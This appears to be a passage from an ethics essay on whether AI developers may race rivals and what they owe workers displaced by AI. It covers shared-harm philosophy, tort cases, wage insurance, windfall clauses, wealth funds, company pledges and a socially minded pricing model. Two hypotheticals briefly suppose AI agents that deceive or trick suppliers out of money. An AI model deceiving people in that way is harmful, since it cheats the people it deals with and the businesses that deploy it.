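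Sharing safety methods with the rival wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a rival who would have held back at a 20% risk might launch once better methods had cut it to 10%. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher one.

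### Two developers who cite each other

Suppose two developers are equally careful and equally far ahead. If both race, the risk of disaster is 10%. If only one stops, it is still 10%, because the other carries on. If both wait for more research, it falls to 2%. Either developer can truthfully say that stopping alone would change nothing, yet by racing they together add eight percentage points to the risk. If we consider only the difference each one makes while the other continues, neither seems responsible for the extra risk.

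The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made the victim worse off, since he would have died anyway, but both acted wrongly. Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

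The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced this problem in *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927). A fire started by a locomotive had joined another fire and destroyed a man's property, which either fire would have destroyed alone. The court held the railway liable for the whole loss, because otherwise two wrongdoers could both escape liability by blaming each other. It would have decided differently if the other fire had had a natural cause. An AI developer's rival is also making a choice, and may be making it for the same reason, though developers sometimes talk about their rivals as if they were a natural fire.

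Pointing to a rival can't excuse wrongful conduct, but the railway case doesn't show which conduct is wrongful. The railway was liable because letting the fire spread was already wrongful, whereas two companies that honestly undercut a translator may have done nothing wrong.

Kagan (2011) describes a harder kind of case, in which enough acts together do harm but no single act seems to matter, whatever the others do. The two developers face an easier case, because once one agrees to wait, the other's decision determines whether the risk is 10% or 2%. Perhaps neither has a duty to stop alone, but each has a strong reason to stop if the other does, and therefore to find out whether the other would.

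### Stopping alone and stopping together

A developer that stops alone may lose its place to a rival, but it might also persuade the public that the danger is real, or slow the race because its rival no longer feels pursued. If the rival is more reckless, stopping might do harm. Glover compares a country that disarms alone among armed enemies, which may be noble but could end in its destruction. Bostrom favours a more limited pause, in which a company that is ahead uses its lead for extra safety work until a competitor catches up. This needs no new laws, but he says it is unclear who is ahead and puts any lead at a few months.

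A conditional promise requires less sacrifice. OpenAI's 2018 charter said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A developer could similarly promise to pause if named rivals did, and let outsiders check. Such promises are fragile because whoever breaks one might win the whole market. Companies that agree to hold back products may also breach competition law. For both reasons, effective joint restraint probably needs government involvement.

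Bostrom warns that a national ban might exempt the armed forces and push AI into military hands, and that an international ban might drive work into secret projects or never end. He thinks a narrower agreement might work, in which the United States and China suspended large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres were idle. These risks are good reasons to design restraint carefully. But they don't excuse a company that says its rivals force it to race and then lobbies against any rule that would bind them all, because its lobbying helps to create the pressure it blames on them.

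An individual employee is usually easier to replace than a company. If an engineer resigns and an equally good one starts three months later, her resignation may delay the project slightly or not at all. But frontier researchers with rare skills are harder to replace, and their reasons for leaving can influence colleagues. Staff can also act together. If two hundred of them told their employer they would leave unless it offered to pause alongside its rivals, the company could hardly replace them all at once.

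An employee who stays to make a system safer should ask what difference she makes, as the company should ask about itself. She may catch a dangerous fault that her replacement would have missed, or her reputation may only make a reckless project look respectable. Glover considers a scientist who takes the weapons job planning to work as slowly as he can without being dismissed. This could slow the research, but he would have to lie every day, and Glover doubts that he could keep the dishonesty out of the rest of his life. An employee who openly refuses one task and explains why avoids this dishonesty and shows her colleagues that they wouldn't be refusing alone.

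## What developers owe to those who lose

A developer with a good reason to go ahead may still owe something to the people who lose by it. The translator might ask for compensation, a share of the profits, help finding other work, or at least a warning. What she can claim, and from whom, depends on why she would be owed anything.

### Debts and their grounds

The clearest debts are to people who were wronged. If a manufacturer's AI agent tricks a supplier out of $1,200, the manufacturer owes her $1,200, even if it made no profit that year. The developer shares the debt if it knew that its agents tended to deceive people and sold the agents without disclosing this. The debt covers only the loss the wrong caused. A novelist could therefore claim for the sales she lost through unlawful copying of her book, but not for every sale she lost to AI.

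People can also owe compensation without having done anything wrong. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the crew of a steamship kept it tied to a dock in Duluth during a violent storm, and the waves threw it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the crew had acted sensibly but upheld a $500 award against the shipowner, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owners' expense. A developer may likewise prosper at the translator's expense, but she never owned her clients the way the dock owners owned their dock. The case therefore gives more support to authors whose books went into a model than to drivers or call-centre workers, unless Duncan is right that inventors own their inventions only if they compensate the people they displace.

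Someone who benefits from a harm can owe repayment even if another person caused it. A woman who inherits a stolen painting must give it back, even though she didn't steal it. It is harder to show that people must repay honest gains, but it seems unfair for some to grow rich from a change that ruins others and share none of what they gain. This reasoning applies to everyone who gains from AI, including employers who save on wages and customers who get cheap translations. The developer may gain little by comparison. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2% of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers.

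Being able to help can also create a duty to help. Nye's selfish man must save the drowning child, although he didn't push the child into the pond. A rich developer has this kind of duty to displaced workers who face destitution, but so does a rich supermarket chain. The duty is owed first to those in greatest need, so a translator who now earns $35,000 may have to wait behind a family abroad that can't afford food. Unlike a supermarket, developers know what their next systems can do and decide when to release them, which gives them other ways to help. This ability may give them special duties about how they act, even if it gives them no special duty to pay.

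Finally, citizens can owe each other protection against misfortune, which they provide through the state and pay for through taxes. Bruenig (2026) argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* that rich countries already know how to do this. At any given time, most Americans don't have a job, because they are children, retired or caring for someone, and the welfare state exists to get income to people like them. On this view, the translator has a claim against the state, and it would be just as strong if she had lost the work to a flood or a change in fashion.

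### Developers as ordinary taxpayers

If most displacement wrongs nobody, the citizenship view suggests that a developer owes displaced workers no more than any other taxpayer with the same income does. Two neighbours who lose similar jobs, one to AI and one to imports, need the same help. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* therefore favours helping displaced workers whatever the cause. The cause is also often impossible to determine. A bank might close a branch because of chatbots, high interest rates or bad management. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a scheme only for people displaced by AI would be hard to administer and would seem unfair to everyone else.

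Supporters of this view can add that a special charge on developers would discourage useful inventions. Companies that make spreadsheet software do not have to compensate the bookkeepers it displaced.

If developers owe the same as other taxpayers, they shouldn't owe less, but their owners might currently pay a lower rate. In the most severe scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, all the extra income from AI goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. They estimate that the federal government would collect about 15% of this income, compared with an average tax rate of 25.9% for the same households. A developer that claims to owe only what other taxpayers owe therefore has a reason to support closing this gap, and its claim is much weaker if it lobbies to keep the gap.

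Insurance also offers a precedent for charging some people more without blaming them. American states generally set an employer's unemployment tax partly by how many of its former workers have claimed benefits, so a company that lays off many people pays more, even if every layoff was lawful and sensible. This precedent applies most directly to deployers, since they decide whether to dismiss people, retrain them or let them work shorter hours. Deployers also know who will lose, which developers rarely do, and they often owe those workers something for years of loyalty.

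As the taxpayer view holds, a developer that has wronged nobody doesn't seem to owe each displaced worker a payment. But a government could reasonably tax AI companies more if their products add to the cost of protecting everyone, just as it charges employers for layoffs.

### A loss of $125,000

Suppose a worker earning $50,000 loses her job to AI, is out of work for six months and then earns 20% less for ten years. She loses $25,000 while she looks for work and $10,000 in each of the next ten years, or $125,000 altogether. A thousand such workers would lose $125 million. Because money received now can earn interest, a lump sum of about $110,000 invested at 3% would cover each worker's loss.

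Suppose these workers' employers used to pay them $50 million a year, and instead pay $20 million a year for AI, of which $5 million is profit for the developer. Over ten years the employers save $300 million and the developer makes $50 million.

Full compensation would cost the developer two and a half times what it earned from these customers. The employers could afford it from less than half of their savings. But if their competitors adopt the same AI, the employers may have to lower their prices, which would pass much of the $300 million to their own customers. A developer or employer that had to pay in full might then go bankrupt, even though society had gained enough to compensate everyone.

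Insurance costs less because it covers only part of the loss. *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* (Casselman, 2026) reports that unemployment benefits last up to 26 weeks in most American states. If they replaced half of the worker's wages for that long, she would get $12,500. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. If it covered half of her pay cut for two years, she would get another $10,000, which would still leave her $102,500 short.

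A levy could tax either profits or use. The table compares what each scheme would pay over ten years if all the money went to these workers.

| Scheme | For each worker | For 1,000 workers | Share of the loss | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | $125,000 | $125 million | 100% | Developer, employers or both |
| Unemployment benefits and wage insurance | $22,500 | $22.5 million | 18% | Employers through payroll taxes, and other taxpayers |
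| 10% levy on the developer's profit | $5,000 | $5 million | 4% | Developer |
| 5% levy on spending on AI | $10,000 | $10 million | 8% | Employers, unless the developer cuts its price |

Even a 100% levy would raise only $50,000 per worker. It would raise nothing from a developer that was losing money, whereas a levy on use would raise money from the start. The figures would differ if the developer had few competitors and could keep more of the gain, because repayment would then fall mainly on the developer.

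### Insurance for displaced workers

The United States has tried wage insurance through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for people who lost jobs because of international trade. It paid workers aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Congress let the programme lapse, and nobody who lost a job after June 2022 can claim. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that eligibility for wage insurance substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. Experiments in Canada and Germany had less encouraging results.

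Wage insurance can also look unfair. Suppose two people work side by side in a warehouse for $40,000 a year. One gets a $5,000 top-up because she used to earn $50,000, while the other has never earned more than $40,000 and gets nothing. Dynan and colleagues suggest that workers could fund the scheme through a tax on wages, which would make it more like ordinary insurance. This would answer the fairness complaint, but people who had gained nothing from AI would then help pay for its effects.

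A limited scheme need not be expensive. In *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, Brainard, Litan and Warren proposed covering half of a worker's loss for two years, up to $10,000 a year. They estimated that this would cost about $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per US worker. They made that estimate when people were worried about offshoring, and a wave of automation could push the cost far higher. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Brookings, 2026) proposes a scheme for workers displaced by AI.

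Private insurance is another possibility. Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, suggested policies that would pay out if machines took most jobs, and thought technology companies might buy them for their employees. He estimated that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. Covering the full $125,000 loss at the same risk would cost about $1,250. Such insurance is cheap only while mass unemployment seems unlikely, and an insurer would need large reserves to pay millions of claims at once.

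Equitable Growth, an economic research group, argued in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* in November 2026 that uncertainty about how many jobs AI will destroy is no excuse for failing to help workers now. The group's earlier *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* explained why unemployment insurance would miss many people. Some eligible workers never apply because the rules confuse them or the forms are too complicated, and the growth of gig work means that fewer people qualify. A freelance translator whose clients gradually leave might get nothing, although she loses as much as an employee who is laid off.

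Some proposals would repair that system. Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants federal wage insurance and a national minimum benefit that lasts longer when layoffs rise. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) would have unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, so that people who lose their jobs gain an organisation that can bargain for them. *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) combines insurance for workers displaced by AI with a small cash payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector. The government could increase the payment if jobs became permanently scarce.

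Solon, a Hudson Institute fellow, and Gramm, a former Republican senator, object that earlier adjustment programmes did little for the workers and raised costs for everyone else. The evidence on retraining partly supports them. Dynan and colleagues report mixed results for government retraining programmes overall, but substantial and lasting gains from those that screen applicants and train them for jobs local employers need to fill. These findings are a reason to design retraining carefully, and perhaps to rely more on cash payments when nobody knows which jobs will last.

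### Windfalls, wealth funds and taxes on use

A windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020, is an AI company's binding promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. The company would make the promise well before it knew how successful it would be. Unlike an insurance payout, the amount would depend on the company's profit rather than on people's losses. Suppose a company promises 20% of any annual profit above 1% of world output. If world output is $120 trillion a year, the threshold is $1.2 trillion. If the company made $1.5 trillion, it would give away 20% of the last $300 billion, or $60 billion. If it made $100 billion, it would give away nothing, however many people it had displaced.

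A company gives up little by making such a promise while enormous profits still seem unlikely, but if it becomes that rich, it may find ways to escape the promise. OpenAI once had a related rule. *Price of Intelligence* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2025) explains that OpenAI's investors could earn only a fixed multiple of what they had put in, after which the company's mission took priority. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

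A public wealth fund would give citizens a share of the gains even if no single company made a fortune. The government would invest on everyone's behalf and pay out some of the returns, as Alaska has done with its oil money since 1982. If a fund of $1 trillion paid out 4% a year, each of 340 million Americans would get about $118. To pay everyone the $10,000 a year that the displaced worker loses, the fund would need $85 trillion at the same payout rate. A fund is therefore a poor way to compensate a few people for heavy losses, but it could become important if most people lost their wages and AI made capital far more valuable.

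In The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, Paolo Natali argues that displaced workers should own part of the capital that replaced them, because compensation is at best a temporary remedy. Ownership would give them an income that doesn't depend on continued political support, and perhaps some say in how companies use the machines. But a share in one AI company is risky for someone without a job to depend on.

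Governments could tax AI use by computing power, by the amount of text a model processes, or by the revenue it earns. Representative Greg Casar, writing in The American Prospect, calls for an AI tax that would slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme. These aims can conflict, because the more automation the tax prevents, the less money it raises. A tax on all use would also charge a clinic that uses AI to read more scans at the same rate as a company that uses it to replace staff. Taxing only the uses that replace people would be fairer, but someone would have to determine which uses those are.

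### What the companies have promised and paid

By mid-2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had announced about $50 million in grants through a programme for community organisations. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it awarded $40.5 million to 208 American groups in December 2025 and later added $9.5 million for groups that use AI in fields such as health. The money could do a lot of good, but it is charity for communities in general. If it were paid as compensation, it would cover the losses of 400 workers like the one in the example.

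The foundation's promises are much larger. It committed another $50 million to the same fund for 2026. In May 2026 it pledged an initial $250 million for research on AI's economic effects and help for workers and communities (Allwork.Space, *OpenAI’s Nonprofit Arm Pledges $250 Million To Help Workers*, 2026). That would fully compensate 2,000 such workers, though not all of it will go to people who have lost jobs. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $1 billion that it expects to divide among curing diseases, jobs, resilience to AI's dangers and community programmes, although the headline of Beaty's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, mentions only jobs.

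RAISE US, which helped produce the estimate of missing white-collar jobs, is a bipartisan nonprofit. Former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo founded it to help workers through the transition. It started with more than $500 million, according to Fortune (2026). Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* lists Anthropic and Bank of America among its launch partners. Raimondo opposes both slowing AI down and paying everyone a basic income.

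All of these sums are far smaller than the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books. It settled because authors had a legal claim against it, which displaced workers normally don't have.

The companies' other proposals mostly concern what governments should do. The Decoder reported that, in an April 2026 paper, OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on earnings from AI, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. AI companies would supply some of the fund's starting money. In *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) treats the paper as advertising by a company preparing to sell shares to the public. Google has endorsed eight bipartisan proposals, mainly on training and support for workers, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*.

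Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. When unemployment is about 5%, it recommends wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for employers that retain and retrain staff, and investment accounts for every American, partly funded with shares in AI companies. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and add monthly payments for people who have used them up. If unemployment rose above all historical peaks, benefits would move towards the same minimum for everyone, and governments might need wealth funds, a basic income or levies on AI use.

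Anthropic admits that the investment accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. It also says it is ready to pay its "fair share", and that AI companies have an obligation to share transformative returns broadly. This implies that AI companies owe more than other companies do. But it is a promise about large future returns, and nobody can hold a company to a fair share until someone specifies the amount. A better test will be whether OpenAI and Anthropic support particular tax bills that would cost them money.

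### Warning people honestly

Some duties cost a developer little money but may restrict its public statements or delay its sales. American law already requires most large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. If the worker in the example used that time to cut her job search from six months to four, she would save about $8,300. Notice wouldn't reduce the $100,000 she loses over the following ten years, so it can't replace compensation. But an employer that has decided to automate has little excuse for withholding notice.

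A developer can warn the people it may displace by publishing what its systems do well, which jobs its customers use them for and what it expects from the next model. Students and trainees would benefit most, because they can still choose a different career. Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude in different occupations, and it supports rules that would require AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their models and what happens to workers.

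A false warning can also do harm. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Almost a decade later, American hospitals still had trouble finding enough radiologists. Someone who gave up the profession on that advice lost a good career. In May 2025 Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10 or 20% within one to five years. The evidence so far shows weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI but nothing on that scale, though the warning could still prove right because the five years aren't over.

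To warn people fairly, a developer would have to say how likely the loss is and when it might come, and admit what it doesn't know. Companies have reasons to exaggerate what their systems can do when they talk to investors and to play down the effects when they talk to workers. One simple safeguard is to tell both groups the same thing. If a company raises money by predicting that AI will do most office work within three years, it can't honestly tell office workers not to worry.

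### How fast to release

Releasing AI more slowly can prevent losses that no government programme would fully make up for. Dynan and colleagues note that when demand for a skill falls gradually, some workers retire and newcomers choose other fields, so fewer people lose their jobs. The Argument describes research on telephone operators which found that automation harmed the women who already had those jobs, while later generations found other work.

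Suppose the worker in the example is 58 and plans to retire at 65. If she loses her job now, she loses $25,000 in the first six months and $10,000 a year for the remaining six and a half years, a total of $90,000. If she loses it three years from now, she loses $60,000. The three-year delay would save her $30,000, but customers would go without the cheaper service during that time. Delay would help a new graduate less, unless it gave her time to train for something else.

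Anthropic says it would support government rules to manage the pace of displacement once disruption reached the level it associates with 10% unemployment. It thinks such rules must apply to every company, since one that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. This is a good reason to want a common rule, but 10% is a late point to start. Young people can fail to find first jobs while general unemployment stays low, and wages can rise before they collapse. Rules that took effect earlier, perhaps when employment fell sharply in one occupation, would protect more people.

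### How a socially minded company would set its prices

In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Lehr and Restrepo ask what a company should charge if it cares about society as well as profit. They model a company with a monopoly on an AI system that can do a certain kind of work. A low price makes the service widely available but pushes workers' wages down quickly.

A monopolist that wants only profit follows what economists call Lerner's rule:

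(P − C) / P = 1 / ε,

where P is the price, C is the cost of producing one more unit, and ε measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises. If ε is 3, the price should be one and a half times the cost. A socially minded company replaces the 1 with a number M:

M = 1 − μ + μD + λS.

Here μ is the weight the company gives to people's welfare compared with its own profit. D is positive if the AI competes mostly with poorer households and negative if it competes mostly with richer ones. S measures the wage disruption that cheaper AI would cause, and λ is the weight the company gives to that disruption. If μ is a half and the other terms are zero, M is a half, and a company facing the same customers would charge only 1.2 times its cost.

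Lehr and Restrepo applied the model to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI could do each job at half the cost of a human worker. A company interested only in profit would start with a markup of about 32% over cost and raise it to 50% as workers left the occupation and stopped competing with it. A company that also gave weight to total welfare would start at about 15% and end at 20%. For a service that cost $20 an hour to provide, the profit-only company's price would rise from about $26.40 to $30, and the other company's from about $23 to $24.

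Concern for poorer households hardly changed these prices. Cashiers earn little, but many live with someone who earns more, and on average their households are at the 42nd percentile of income. Many of the poorest households have no wages to lose. Concern about disruption mattered more. A company that cared about profit, welfare and stability would at first mark up AI that replaced low-paid workers by 33% and AI that replaced high-paid workers by 15%, then settle at 20% for both.

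Lehr and Restrepo conclude that AI companies with a lot of market power usually serve society best by not exploiting that power, except perhaps at the very start. They also argue against taxing AI to protect workers. A monopolist already sells too little AI at too high a price, which protects workers at customers' expense. A tax would raise the price further but help workers only modestly more.

This argument is weaker if several companies compete, as the leading developers now do. Lehr and Restrepo find that competition brings prices closer to cost, so there is less reason to cut them further to widen access and more reason to go slowly to limit disruption. In their model, the company can also set a separate price for each occupation it replaces, whereas a general-purpose AI model often costs the same whether it translates a novel or answers a patient's questions. The early period can also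 be long for workers. In the economic model, they leave an affected occupation at 4% a year, so half of them are still there after 17 years.

A higher price gives workers time but no money, since the company keeps what customers pay. The model leaves out risks to human survival, and it weighs some people's losses against other people's gains, so it can't be used to determine what a company owes a particular translator. It may be most useful for checking companies' claims that they put society first. A company that has little competition and charges whatever maximises its profit is giving little weight to anyone else's welfare.

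### When paying isn't enough

Some acts are wrong even if the wrongdoer compensates the victims. A manufacturer that planned to deceive its suppliers and set aside $1,200 to compensate each one would still wrong them all, because they are entitled to decide for themselves whether to take part in such a deal. A developer that knows its system will deceive people has a duty to fix the system or withhold it, and should rely on compensation only for mistakes that happen despite reasonable care.

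Compensation also fails if the loss is larger than anyone can pay. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $5 billion. Its promise to pay for the damage would be worth very little to the victims. If no insurer or government were willing to cover the rest, that would be a strong reason not to release the system.

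Lost work is a harder case because people who lose their jobs often lose purpose and company as well as a wage. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans about a future in which robots could do almost any job better and more cheaply than people. Of those surveyed, 67% thought this would be mostly bad because people need jobs for purpose and dignity, and 21% thought it would be mostly good. In an experiment in a refugee camp, having a job improved people's wellbeing more than cash alone did, and two-thirds of those employed would have worked without pay for a while.

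But part of this loss may depend on what society expects. Long-term unemployed Germans become much more satisfied with their lives when they retire, even though they still have no job. A society in which few adults worked might come to see not working as normal too. The loss of one occupation seems too weak a reason to stop a technology that benefits many other people, but the loss of nearly all worthwhile work, without anyone's agreement, would be a much stronger reason.

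Voluntary payments would then leave people dependent on a company's goodwill. They would be more secure with a legal right to benefits or property of their own, and they would need one or the other before they lost the bargaining power of being able to strike. A developer that aims to automate most work therefore seems to have a duty to hold back until such rights exist, however generous it intends to be. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for an economy in which most people can't earn a living. Until a government has adopted a workable policy, a promise to look after people can't justify putting them in that position.
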